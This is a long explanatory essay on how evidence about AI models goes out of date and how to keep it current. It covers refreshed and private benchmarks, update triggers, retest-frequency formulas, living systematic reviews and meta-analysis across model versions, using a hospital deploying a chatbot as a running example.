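The ECI is also of little use for judging whether a model is honest or respects limits on its actions, since these depend heavily on what the developer trained it to do with its abilities. OpenAI's launch page for Astra lists a different composite measure of capability, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9 and Astra 61.2. On OpenAI's own computer-use safety test, where lower is better, Sol scored 22.0% and Astra 2.4%. The two capability scores alone gave no reason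 to expect such a large difference.

Researchers could build a separate scale for safety, but refusals wouldn't fit easily on a scale where higher is always better. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score for refusing harmful ones but be useless for everything else. The scale would need to include harmless requests too, and probably report a second number.

### Fresh, private and generated tests

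Test designers have three main ways to slow the ageing of a benchmark, and each makes scores harder to compare over time in a different way.

| Approach | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly refreshed questions | Up-to-date answers and less contamination | Difficulty can change with each new set |
| Private questions | The same questions can stay in use for longer | Outsiders can't check the questions for errors |
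| Generated tasks | A new supply for every test | Scores depend on the program that generates the tasks |

When test questions change, the safest way to keep scores comparable is to run some older models on each new set. OpenAI does this in its system card, printing new results for older models beside Astra's. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because it changes its questions, marking and policies. This method works only while someone can still run the older models.

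The developer's choice of new questions can also favour new models. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks comes from attacks designed to defeat its earlier models, so OpenAI expects those models to do badly on it. Suppose two models are equally good, and each independently fails a random 10% of prompts. If the developer builds a test from the prompts that the older model failed, the older model will score 0% and the newer one about 90%. A fair comparison would need prompts chosen without regard to how either model performed.

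Open research problems make good fresh questions because nobody has an answer for a model to memorise. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the test needs no answer key. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). The test can still measure large improvements, but it can't distinguish between models that solve none. As mathematicians and AI systems publish solutions, the set will gradually stop being a test of unsolved problems, and later models may learn the solutions in training.

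Private questions avoid some of this, but they don't guarantee comparable scores. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well models work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, and some of its tasks are private. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scores 62.7% on these tasks with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. A chart that used one setup for old models and the other for new ones would mix the effects of the model and the software. Secrecy also delays the discovery of mistakes, since only people with access to the questions can check them. FrontierMath's large correction came more than a year after the benchmark's release.

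Generated tasks work best when a program can control their difficulty exactly. For instance, a program could produce thousands of new sums with six-digit numbers and calculate the answers. Tests of conversation are harder to generate. OpenAI uses simulated users to test how models respond to people with mental health problems, and each conversation changes according to the model's replies. This can reveal problems that appear only after many messages, but two models may be tested on quite different conversations. If another language model plays the user, replacing that model could also change the scores, so researchers need to record which model they used and preserve it.

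The hospital could use the same methods if it replaces its 200 exam questions with a harder set. If it runs both sets on GPT-4o and GPT-6 Luna before GPT-4o shuts down, it will have two models to link the tests rather than Luna alone.

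## Watching for changes that call for new evidence

Suppose the hospital is satisfied with GPT-6 Luna's answers and switches to it in January. Someone then has to notice when Luna's test score stops applying. Evidence surveillance means regularly checking for new studies, releases or incidents that could change a conclusion. It helps the hospital decide when a new test is worth running, so that it doesn't waste effort testing after every announcement or endanger patients by waiting for a bad answer to reach one of them.

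The hospital would start by listing the claims it relies on, for example that Luna answers at least 68% of the exam questions correctly and that doctors catch its mistakes when they sign off replies. Next to each claim, the hospital would write what could make it false. A new version of Luna could change the score, and doctors could read replies less carefully if the clinic got busier. The hospital would then decide where news of each change is likely to appear and who will look for it.

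When that person finds a change, they grade it and choose between keeping the old result, running a bridging test (a smaller test that checks whether a result from the earlier model still holds) and redoing the whole test. The hospital should decide in advance which events or thresholds require a retest, known as update triggers, as some AI developers do in their safety policies. Otherwise, staff who like the current tool may be tempted to dismiss a change as minor.

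### The RAND and Ottawa methods

Medical organisations used to schedule updates to their reviews at fixed intervals. From 2002, Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, had a policy of updating each one every two years. But *Surveillance and Identification of Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (Newberry, Ahmadzai and Motala, 2013) reports that a comparison of 254 updates from 2002 with the 1998 versions found changed conclusions in only 23 (9%).

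Two research groups developed ways to find the reviews that most needed an update. The method from RAND, a US research organisation, is to repeat the original literature search in a few journals and ask experts whether each conclusion still holds. The University of Ottawa's method is to check for predefined signals, without consulting outside experts. These are the signals that Shojania and colleagues counted in their survival study, such as a major trial with the opposite result. A trial counts as major if it appeared in one of five leading general journals or had at least three times as many participants as the largest trial in the review.

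The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) tried both methods on three reports about omega-3 fatty acids. The methods gave similar signals, and the agency combined them. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* (Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure. Six months after a review came out, one person searched five general journals and about five specialist ones, and checked the results for Ottawa's signals. The team also polled experts and looked for safety alerts from regulators in the US, the UK and Canada. It then labelled each conclusion up to date, possibly out of date, probably out of date or out of date, and gave the review a low, medium or high priority for updating. A single outdated conclusion could justify a high priority if following it might harm patients.

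Of the 24 reviews the programme assessed in its first 18 months, 2 received high priority, 5 medium and 17 low. Older reviews and those with more new studies tended to rank higher, but no cut-off for either reliably picked out the reviews that needed an update. One large trial can overturn a review, even though many small trials that agree with it may change nothing. When the team rechecked ten of the reviews about six months later, only 8 of their 265 conclusions had moved to a worse label. Ahmadzai and colleagues therefore recommended yearly checks.

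### How well the verdicts predicted real updates

Checking whether surveillance misses anything requires updating even the reviews that seem up to date, which organisations rarely pay for. AHRQ happened to update nine reviews that the RAND team had graded in 2009, including two graded as low priority. In *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews*, Shekelle, Motala and colleagues (2014) matched 127 of the 149 original conclusions to conclusions in the updates.

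| Verdict in 2009 | Conclusions | Result of the full update |
|---|---|---|
| Still valid | 85 | 83 held, 1 changed in part, 1 was wrong |
| Possibly out of date | 27 | 11 changed, 16 did not |
| Probably out of date | 7 | All changed |
| Out of date | 8 | 4 changed, 4 changed in part |

Shekelle and colleagues rated the match between the surveillance verdict and the update as good for 83% of the conclusions. That is only a little better than calling every conclusion valid, which would have been right 78% of the time because 99 of the 127 didn't change. The method did much better at finding the conclusions that needed attention. At least 28 changed wholly or in part, and surveillance had flagged 26 of them. It also raised 16 false alarms, all with the mildest warning.

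The RAND team clearly missed one change. The original review concluded that surgery and drugs worked equally well for acid reflux, but the update favoured surgery, partly because of a study that came out after the surveillance search. The team also knew its own predictions when it judged how accurate they were, so a separate team might have found a weaker match.

### Sources to watch for AI

A search of leading journals would find most news about AI models too late, because publication takes so long. The hospital also has to watch the product, since the provider can change it while people are using it.

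NICE, which writes guidance for England's health service, has moved from scheduled checks towards watching for events. Its *Principles of the interim surveillance process and methods* set out checks every two years, with more thorough ones after four and eight years. A later process, described in *Ensuring that published guidelines are current and accurate*, responded to events such as a key study or a drug's withdrawal, and always put safety first. When NICE publishes guidance under its current rules (NICE, 2025), it decides which trials or expected changes in technology to track. If the guidance remains valid but a newer version of a technology comes out, NICE can publish a document comparing the two versions. This resembles a bridging test, but the document contains technical and pricing information and may not include new measurements.

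For an AI system, the main sources have different gaps:

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes | New models and announced fixes | Changes the provider considers too small to mention |
| Retirement notices | The last date for comparing old and new models | Changes before that date |
| System cards | The developer's safety results for a new model | Problems specific to the hospital's use |
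| Incident reports | Failures in real use | Failures that nobody recognised, and how common any failure is |
| New studies | Independent tests and effects on people | The newest models |
| Fixed prompts, rerun on a schedule | Unannounced changes in behaviour | Changes on topics the prompts don't cover |

Many of the notices in these sources will be irrelevant. Between 2 and 5 November 2026, OpenAI's release notes covered outgoing phone calls, two image models and a cybersecurity model, none of which would affect Luna's exam score. Relevant notices can also apply differently to different customers. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, business and education customers could still use it in customised assistants until 3 April 2026.

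Even a withdrawal may not be final. RAND's team had advised deleting a conclusion about endoscopic treatments for acid reflux because the devices had left the market, but one was still in use and another later returned. Similarly, Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, less than a month after launching it, so a team that had deleted its results when the model was withdrawn would have needed them again.

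### Matching triggers to claims

Iacono proposes different responses for four types of claim. The examples here apply them to the hospital.

| Type of claim | Example | How easily it changes | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | Luna answers 68% of the questions correctly | Easily, after a major successor or a change in the test software | Date the claim, note newer releases, and run a bridging test if the conclusion may change |
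| Behaviour of a product | Luna declines to suggest doses for children | Easily, when the product, access route or policy changes | Record the full configuration and set a trigger for material changes |
| Error patterns and their causes | Luna confuses drugs with similar names | Varies, and a pattern can outlast a change in score | Retest typical failures and borderline cases |
| Effects on people and institutions | Nurses stop checking the answers | Often slowly | Ask whether the effect depends on the model's ability or the product's design |

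Iacono's suggested triggers include a major successor in the same family, the tested model's retirement, a material change in tools or routing, and a review date. The bridging test should use the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as difficult or safety-critical questions. If the hospital picks 30 hard questions, Luna's successor may well score below 68% on them even if it is no worse than Luna. A fair comparison uses Luna's saved answers to the same 30 questions.

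Iacono's own paper shows when keeping a result is reasonable. Google released new models within days of the audit's cutoff, but the audit measured the age of models in published studies, which doesn't depend on how well any model performs. Iacono left the findings unchanged and set a review for 17 July 2027, or sooner if important new evidence appears.

Nobody has validated the table, and Iacono says researchers still need to find out whether small bridging tests predict the results of full reruns. A study like Shekelle and colleagues' could answer this if it reran the tests for every claim, including those that should hold according to the table.

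### How often to retest

If the hospital retests on a fixed schedule, it can estimate how much of the time its latest result will be out of date. Suppose material changes, meaning those that would alter the conclusion, arrive at random at an average rate of L per year, and the hospital retests every T years. The chance that no change has occurred by time t after a test is e^(−Lt). Averaging this from one test to the next (integrating from 0 to T and dividing by T) gives the share of time for which the result is current:

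(1 − e^(−LT)) ÷ (LT)

The result is out of date for the rest of the time:

1 − (1 − e^(−LT)) ÷ (LT)

*Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, by Cho and Garcia-Molina, derives the same formula for search engines, which have to keep their copies of web pages current. If changes happen every three months on average, L is 4 per year. If tests are run every six months, T is 0.5 years and LT is 2, so the latest test result is out of date 57% of the time.

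| Time between tests | Out of date if changes come every 3 months on average | Out of date if changes come once a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15% | 4% |
| 3 months | 37% | 12% |
| 6 months | 57% | 21% |
| 12 months | 75% | 37% |

Yearly checks, which suited AHRQ's reviews, would therefore leave a claim that changes every three months out of date most of the time.

The formula assumes that changes are independent, that they arrive at a constant average rate, and that each one leaves the result out of date until the next test. Real releases may not follow this pattern. If changes came exactly every three months and the hospital tested every six months without regard to the release dates, its result would be out of date 75% of the time, not 57%. If changes came in bunches, the figure would be lower than 57%, because a second change has no effect on a result that is already out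 of date.

The formula also holds only if results are available immediately. If a monthly test takes another month to mark and report, the hospital is always using a result that is between one and two months old, and the share of time that result is out of date rises from 15% to 39% (1 − e^(−1/3) × 0.85). Speeding up the marking may therefore help more than testing more often.

The rate of change is hard to know. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues detected 0.8 changes per endpoint per year at the hosting company Chutes, 1.3 at Microsoft's Azure and 2.2 at Fireworks. If all of these changes were material, results from a test repeated every six months would be out of date 18%, 26% and 39% of the time, respectively. Many probably weren't, and the Azure rate comes from only two changes.

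A team with several claims also has to divide its tests between them. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that testing the fastest-changing claims most often can keep claims current less of the time, on average, than testing them all equally. Suppose one claim changes once a year and another nine times, and the team can run ten tests a year. If it splits the tests one to nine, each claim is current 63% of the time. If it splits them equally, the slow claim is current 91% of the time and the fast one 46%, an average of 69%. The equal split has the higher average because it uses fewer tests on the fast claim, whose results soon expire. It is better only if the claims matter equally, so a safety claim may still deserve more tests.

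### Combining schedules with announcements

A hospital that retests whenever the provider announces a material change can do much better than one that retests on a fixed schedule. If there are four changes a year, the provider announces all of them, and the hospital can retest immediately, then four tests a year keep its result current.

But if the provider announces only half of the changes, the result is out of date half the time, because the hospital won't have retested if the most recent change was unannounced. Adding a test every three months reduces this to 18%. The result is then out of date only if something has changed since the last scheduled test, which is the case 37% of the time, and the latest change was unannounced, which is the case in half of those instances. The hospital would run about six tests a year. Testing monthly would take twelve and leave the result out of date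 only slightly less often, 15% of the time.

This calculation treats every announcement as a real change, but announcements can be unreliable. In *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) studied the notices that websites send to tell search engines a page has changed. In one large dataset, a real change followed fewer than one in five notices, and fewer than half of the changes came with a notice. This is partly because websites and search engines disagree about what counts as a change. An AI provider and a hospital might well disagree about that too.

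Busa-Fekete and colleagues lower the estimated chance that a copy is still current each time a notice arrives. Suppose two unannounced changes a year would affect the hospital's claim, and one notice in five reports a material change. A month after a test, if no notice has arrived, the chance that the result still holds is 85% (e^(−2/12)). One notice at that point lowers it to 68% (0.85 × 0.8). If four notices in five reported material changes, one notice would lower it to 17%. A hospital that retests when the chance drops below 70% would retest after a month if it received one of the less reliable notices, or after about two months if it received none.

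### Changes that nobody announces

Outsiders catch unannounced changes mainly by rerunning fixed prompts, and some of these changes are large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

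A fixed model name doesn't rule this out. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used one of the Claude 4.6 snapshots. In June, when asked for a low level of thinking, the model did some before 59% of its answers. Later, the same request produced no thinking. One of the study's measures of bias had halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The hospital should likewise record Luna's results by type of question.

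Frequent reruns also produce false alarms. To allow for them, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a null test, which runs the same version twice to see how much its answers differ by chance. In the GPT-4 study with the prime numbers, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation by giving each prompt to two models 20 or 30 times.

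Testing each week's score separately can miss a small, lasting decline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends change-point detection, which uses the whole series of results. One classic version keeps a running total. Suppose Luna usually gets 45 of 50 fixed questions right. Each week, the hospital adds 44 minus the new score to the total, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and investigates when it reaches 8. Scores of 42, 43, 41 and 42 would bring the total to 2, 3, 6 and then 8, so the hospital would investigate in the fourth week even though no single score was alarming. A lower limit would catch real declines sooner but cause more false alarms.

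Small, frequent checks can keep costs down if their results determine when to run the expensive tests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system called Stability Monitor that makes such checks, comparing samples of an endpoint's answers over time and raising an alert when they shift. The hospital could respond to an alert with a bridging test, and rerun all 200 questions only if that test found a material difference. A trial with doctors and patients can't be repeated after every alert, so evidence about people has to be renewed more sparingly.

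The marking can also change. If a language model marks the answers, its provider may update it without notice, and Luna's score could fall even though its answers are as good as before. *MOSS* (2026) treats this as a long-term risk. It describes a system for monitoring search and recommendation tools that records which model did the marking in every run. The hospital could also have the marking model re-mark the same set of saved answers each time. If those answers also get lower marks than before, the marking model has probably changed, and the hospital should fix the marking before it retests Luna.

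## Living systematic reviews

The hospital's checks cover only the claims it relies on. To keep the evidence current on a wider question, such as whether AI tutors help children learn mathematics, researchers also have to find every new study and decide whether it changes the answer. In a living systematic review, a team does this continually, following rules it set in advance. Medical researchers have developed the method since 2014, and researchers studying AI in classrooms and clinics have begun to use it.

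### How a living review runs

Cochrane (2019) sets three conditions for starting a living systematic review. The question has to be a priority for people who make health decisions, the existing evidence has to leave the answer uncertain, and the team has to expect new studies that could change the conclusions. The team also needs enough people for the work, including someone to manage the searches and at least two authors who can screen new records every month.

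The team first writes a protocol, which sets out how often it will search, when it will add new studies and when it will stop. It then publishes a complete review as a baseline. From then on, it searches the main databases and trial registries every month, and what it does next depends on what it finds:

| Result of the search | What the team does | What readers get |
|---|---|---|
| No new studies | Leaves the review as it is | A note with the date of the last search |
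| New studies that probably won't change the conclusions | Adds them later, if the editors agree | A note with the number of studies waiting |
| New studies that probably will change the conclusions | Updates the whole review and keeps searching every month | A note with the expected date of the update, then a new version |

A reader who opens the review in June can see that the team searched in May and found nothing important, even if the latest full version is a year old. Teams that expect many new studies can instead update on a fixed schedule, such as every four months.

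The review team has to judge whether a new study could change the conclusions. They can try to predict this, or add the new data and rerun the analysis. Shojania and colleagues used a 50% change in effect size as their signal, but Cochrane notes that nobody has established a numerical threshold for publishing a new version. A team may also update because a study reports a serious new side effect, or because the evidence has become more or less certain.

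Each year, the team should check whether the three conditions still apply. It takes the review out of living mode if the question no longer matters (for instance, because doctors have stopped using the treatment), the answer has become reasonably certain, or important new studies have stopped appearing. Lack of money or staff can also end a living review. Ideally, the team then publishes one last update and explains why it is stopping.

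De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025) mention in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* that Cochrane plans a new handbook chapter on living reviews. The main change since 2019 is a reporting standard published by Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024) in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*. It adds four items and 29 more detailed requirements to the usual checklist for systematic reviews. Teams must report the schedule for each step, changes in the methods and results since the previous version, and each version's authors. They must also give their plan for retiring the review or state that they don't have one.

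Cochrane had kept the word "living" out of titles because a review might later leave living mode. Akl and colleagues require it in the title, along with a version number. Between versions, they recommend a status notice with the date of the last search, any eligible studies found since the latest version, and whether the review is continuing. Their standard covers only reporting, so a team that searches once a year can comply if it reports that schedule.

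### Why living reviews lapse

Many living reviews get few updates. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) covers 76 reviews found by April 2021, with a median of two versions each. The median includes protocols, according to *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews*, which analysed the same reviews. A protocol and a baseline review with no updates would therefore count as two versions. However, 63% of the reviews were about COVID-19, so their teams had little more than a year to publish anything.

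Teams that published updates were usually close to schedule, with a median gap of 1.12 times the planned interval. Many then stopped, which was the bigger problem. Of the 19 reviews with a planned interval and at least one update, eight (42%) had gone more than three times that interval without a new version. The survey's protocol, *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, treats a review that far behind schedule as no longer living. Yet none of the 76 reviews carried a retirement notice, so readers could easily mistake an abandoned review for a current one.

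De Silva and colleagues looked at Cochrane's 25 living reviews on COVID-19 in June 2023, when most had been out for well over a year. Thirteen had never been updated, and only four had been updated more than once. Six teams had promised updates every four to six months, but only one kept to its schedule.

De Silva and colleagues compared 16 of the reviews with a list of trials kept for Australia's COVID-19 guidelines. The list contained 241 relevant trials, and the reviews had not dealt with 119 of them. Of the missing trials, 69 came out after the latest version of the review, and 49 came out while the review was going through Cochrane's editorial process. These counts don't show whether the missing trials would have changed any conclusions. De Silva and colleagues also interviewed review authors, who generally thought the trials would not have changed them but had trouble telling readers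 so. One said, "We do not need further updates, but there is no way to show that."

The authors also described losing funding, returning to their normal jobs as the pandemic eased, and waiting for editors. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. In an evaluation of pilot reviews cited in *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*, authors spent between 5 minutes and 32 hours a month on a review.

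### AI in mathematics teaching

*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a living meta-analysis of experiments that compare students who learn mathematics with and without generative AI. The team searches every two months and publishes a new version the month after each search. Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews took a median of five months from search to publication. LLAMA LIMA is faster partly because the team posts each version on a preprint server without waiting for peer review.

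Version 6, from November 2026, combines 37 studies with 6,061 participants. On average, students with AI did better by 0.52 standard deviations, with a 95% credible interval of 0.32 to 0.72 (if the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true average is in this range). If test scores follow a bell curve, the average student with AI would do better than about 70% of the students without it.

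The effect was 0.40 in Version 3, in May, and 0.57 in Version 5. For Version 6, the team added five studies and removed two. It had misclassified one of the removed studies, in which the control group had also used AI, so it made its rule on control groups stricter. The other study reported data from another group's paper without acknowledging it. The team also tested four more factors that might influence the effect, and began to measure the amount of teaching in hours instead of by the length of the intervention.

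The fall from 0.57 to 0.52 is small compared with the width of the credible interval, and it combines the effects of the additions and the removals. It therefore isn't evidence that AI tutors have become less useful. Frequent updates also raise the risk of a false positive under conventional significance tests, which is one reason the team uses Bayesian statistics.

The clearest advantage of living reviews is that they can correct mistakes quickly. In 2025, Wang and Fan published a meta-analysis that found large benefits from ChatGPT. Strohmaier and colleagues recount that other researchers posted a reanalysis six days later that pointed to substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with good results were more likely to get published. The journal retracted the paper almost a year later, by which time it was one of the most cited meta-analyses on the subject. Strohmaier and colleagues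 can correct an error in the next version of their review, usually within two months, and list the correction among the changes. Papers that have already cited an earlier figure, such as 0.57, will still contain it, so citations have to include the version number.

The team also checks studies for signs of unreliable data, such as references that don't exist or impossible statistics. It contacts the authors about any doubts. If they don't reply, it leaves the study out, but can restore it if they explain later. These checks don't rule out publication bias. When the team corrects for it, the average effect is 0.50 (interval 0.00 to 0.72). Strohmaier and colleagues also cite a separate analysis across science, technology, engineering and mathematics that found an effect of only 0.08 after a similar correction.

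Frequent searches haven't made the tested technology recent. The studies used these generations of AI:

| Year of the technology | Studies in Version 6 |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 |
| 2022 | 6 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 8 |
| 2026 | 1 |

Of the 37 studies, 28 tested technology from 2024 or earlier. Even the largest, a preprint from August 2026 with 1,628 participants, tested technology from 2024. If the team adds five studies every two months for the next year, all testing technology from 2025 or later, 28 of the 67 studies (42%) will still be about the older technology.

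The average effect is larger in studies with 2025 technology (0.74) than in those with 2022 technology (0.42), but Strohmaier and colleagues found no clear evidence that newer technology was the reason. Part of the increase may come from how teachers used the AI. The effect was 0.68 when AI supplemented regular teaching and 0.09 when it replaced the teacher, though only four studies tested replacement. Seven of the eight studies with 2025 technology used AI as a supplement, compared with 11 of the 17 with technology from 2023 or earlier. The difference between supplementing and replacing teachers may hold longer than the overall average, because classes will still need someone to keep students working when a new model arrives.

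### The International AI Safety Report's Key Updates

Some organisations update a broad report without running a living review. The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 and backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, covers what general-purpose AI can do and its risks. By October, its chair and two lead writers had concluded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) that one report a year was too slow. Independent experts wrote a shorter Key Update that month, and a second followed in November, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025).

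The October update reported that the best AI systems solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, up from about 10% at the start of the year. It also included evidence that a review of trials would leave out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a weapon. Policymakers got this information within months, but parts of it became outdated just as quickly. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

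The protocol and search records of a living systematic review let outsiders check whether the team judged a missing study ineligible or never found it. Bengio and colleagues give no search schedule or inclusion criteria in their account of the Key Update, so readers have to trust the experts' choice of what matters. That is reasonable when a government wants a short overview of a whole field. It works less well for a narrow question such as whether AI tutors help, because leaving out a few unfavourable studies could reverse the answer.

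### When the treatment disappears

The conclusions of a medical review become more certain as it grows, because each new trial tests the same treatment. But a trial of a tutor that runs on GPT-6 Luna adds much less to the evidence on a tutor that ran on GPT-4o, and Luna may have a successor by the time the trial is published.

Model replacement makes it hard to decide what a living review of AI should cover. If a team reviews GPT-4o, the model will be withdrawn in January 2027, and Cochrane counts the withdrawal of a treatment as a reason to end a living review. Papers on GPT-4o will keep appearing after that, but they will be little use to anyone choosing a tutor. If the team reviews AI tutors in general, as Strohmaier and colleagues do, the review can continue indefinitely, but it may reach very certain conclusions about products that are no longer sold.

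Johnson, Duin and colleagues (2026) planned only for new studies in their living review of chatbots in the care of older people. They published the baseline, *Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models*, in March 2026, ten months after their search. It included nine studies, each with between 8 and 28 participants. Seven had used GPT-3.5 or an older model, one had used GPT-4, and one did not report the version.

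Johnson and colleagues plan to wait two years before their next update. They will revise their conclusions if new studies contradict them, many more studies appear, better methods for judging such studies emerge, or the review's users need more evidence. None of these triggers depends on the release of a new model. Two years may be long enough for larger trials to appear, and a monthly search would probably find little in such a small field. But they also justify the interval by how long it takes to develop products, and developers now replace their models much faster than that.

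A few additions to the protocol would make the method fit AI better. At every search, a team could count how many of its studies tested models that are still in use and report the number in the status notice. It could also re-examine conclusions that depend on a model's ability after each major model release, even if no new study has come out. Cochrane already expects teams to decide how to handle "legacy" evidence, such as trials of a drug that has lost its licence. A team reviewing AI could use the same provision to report studies of retired models separately.

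### Rerunning the experiment on each release

Many studies of AI need only a set of prompts and a way to mark the answers. Anyone who has the files can repeat the experiment whenever a new model comes out. Medical researchers can't repeat a drug trial from files alone because every repeat needs new patients. The AI researchers rerun their own experiment on each new model and add the results, instead of waiting for other teams to publish.

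Several projects already do something like this. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* describes a set of fixed tests, and Epoch AI tests new models on FrontierMath. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that measured the length of the software tasks the best AI systems could complete half the time. That length rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025.

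Queen and Zou's retest is the closest to a living review because it started from published conclusions. But the newest models they tested came out in September 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6.2. They would need to keep testing new models for their verdicts to stay current.

Researchers who rerun an experiment could borrow most of Cochrane's rules. Before seeing any results, they could write a protocol that specifies which releases they will test and with what settings. Otherwise, they might publish only the striking results. They would also need version notes for any change in the questions or marking, such as Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath, and a rule for when to stop. A test with one unsolved problem left, like FrontierMath's Tier 4, is a good candidate for retirement.

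Repeating an experiment repeats its flaws. For example, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, so rerunning their test on every new version would never have shown whether the model could tell primes from other numbers. A living review combines experiments by different teams, so a mistake in one design has less influence on the conclusion.

Experiments with people are much harder to keep current. A school can't put 1,628 students through a new trial every two months. Researchers could save the students' messages and send them to each new model to check whether it still gives correct hints. This would work for a student's first message, but later messages depend on the tutor's replies. It also wouldn't show how much students learn from the new model. Measuring that would require another trial, and the team could use the replayed messages to judge when one was worth paying for.

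### Screening with AI

Most records found in a search are irrelevant. For Version 3 of LLAMA LIMA, the team found 263 new records, and only three studies qualified. Cochrane has a program that recognises randomised trials and reduces the number of records to screen by about 30%. Cochrane considers it worthwhile for reviews that get roughly 100 or more records a month. The program would suit LLAMA LIMA poorly, because 17 of the 37 studies in Version 6 weren't randomised.

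Even a suitable tool may not save time on a small review. Johnson and colleagues used ASReview, which applies machine learning to screening, but one author had read the titles and abstracts of all 1,228 records before the software could sort them automatically.

When the tool is a language model, it can go out of date like the models in the studies. Suppose a model catches 95% of relevant records, and its provider replaces it with a version that catches 80%. In a field with 40 relevant studies a year, the team would miss eight instead of two, and would probably not notice, because nobody reads the records the model rejects.

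The team therefore has to validate the tool again whenever the model changes, which it can do by testing the new version on records that people have already judged. If the new version finds all of 60 relevant records, it probably misses fewer than 5% of relevant records in general, because a tool that missed 5% would find all 60 less than one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Many reviews have too few relevant studies for this test. With the 37 studies in LLAMA LIMA, a tool that missed 5% would still find them all 15% of the time.

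Old records can also make the test too easy. The list of studies in LLAMA LIMA is public, so it may be in a later model's training data. And a tool that recognises papers about "ChatGPT" may overlook papers that use newer terms, such as "agent". People therefore also need to check some of the newly rejected records. If the tool wrongly rejects one study out of 260 records, a person who reads 50 of them chosen at random has only a 19% chance of finding it. Reading the records that the tool came closest to accepting would be better.

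Akl and colleagues left the general use of AI out of their standard because it isn't specific to living reviews. But the standard does require a team that starts using a machine-learning tool partway through, or changes how it uses one, to report and justify the change. The team also has to state whether it applied changes in its methods to the studies it had already included. Akl and colleagues illustrate most requirements with passages from published reviews, but they found no examples for this one.

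## Combining results from different model versions

A living review has to combine its studies into an overall result, and in AI those studies have usually tested different versions of a model. In October 2026, a letter in the journal *JMIR AI* objected to a meta-analysis for combining such studies, and its authors replied.

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies in which models screened people for depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or suicide risk. Average sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the model flagged, was 83% for GPT-4 (four results), 70% for GPT-3.5 (four results) and 61% for GPT-3 (five results).

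Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, objected that OpenAI had released several snapshots as "GPT-4", so the name did not refer to a single treatment. GPT-4's score on the prime-number test had dropped sharply between two of these snapshots. The 83% might therefore not describe any system that a doctor could use. Zhang asked for the model version and test date for each pooled study, and for a check on how much the studies that gave no version affected the result. Zhang also wanted the abstract to mention that nobody had formally tested whether GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5.

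In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) answered that treatments in a meta-analysis are rarely identical. They had recorded model versions and test dates in an appendix wherever the original studies reported them. They agreed that the 83% was an average over several related models and didn't show that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5.

The reply corrects Zhang's statement that the team did not extract test dates, an understandable mistake because the paper's methods section mentions only the model's name and type. The comparison with other treatments is weaker than it looks, because a doctor who reads about the average effect of a talking therapy can still offer that therapy but can't offer an average of old snapshots. The two sides largely agree on the main point. Leung and colleagues had declined to pool GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into one figure because they didn't consider such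 a figure meaningful, and Zhang applied the same reasoning to the snapshots of GPT-4.

But Zhang did not show that the snapshots caused the differences between studies. Those differences were large, with an I² (the estimated share of variation beyond chance) of 91% for GPT-4's sensitivity. The studies also used very different material, including diaries, hospital notes and invented cases, and decided who was ill in different ways. I² can't show how much of the variation comes from any one of these, as both sides acknowledge, and no other statistic could with only four results.

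### How pooling works

*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook by Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), describes two standard methods. A fixed-effect meta-analysis usually assumes that every study measures the same true value and that the results differ only by chance. It takes a weighted average:

pooled result = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 ÷ SEᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the result of study i, and SEᵢ is its standard error, the typical size of its chance error. A study with a standard error of two percentage points counts four times as much as one with a standard error of four.

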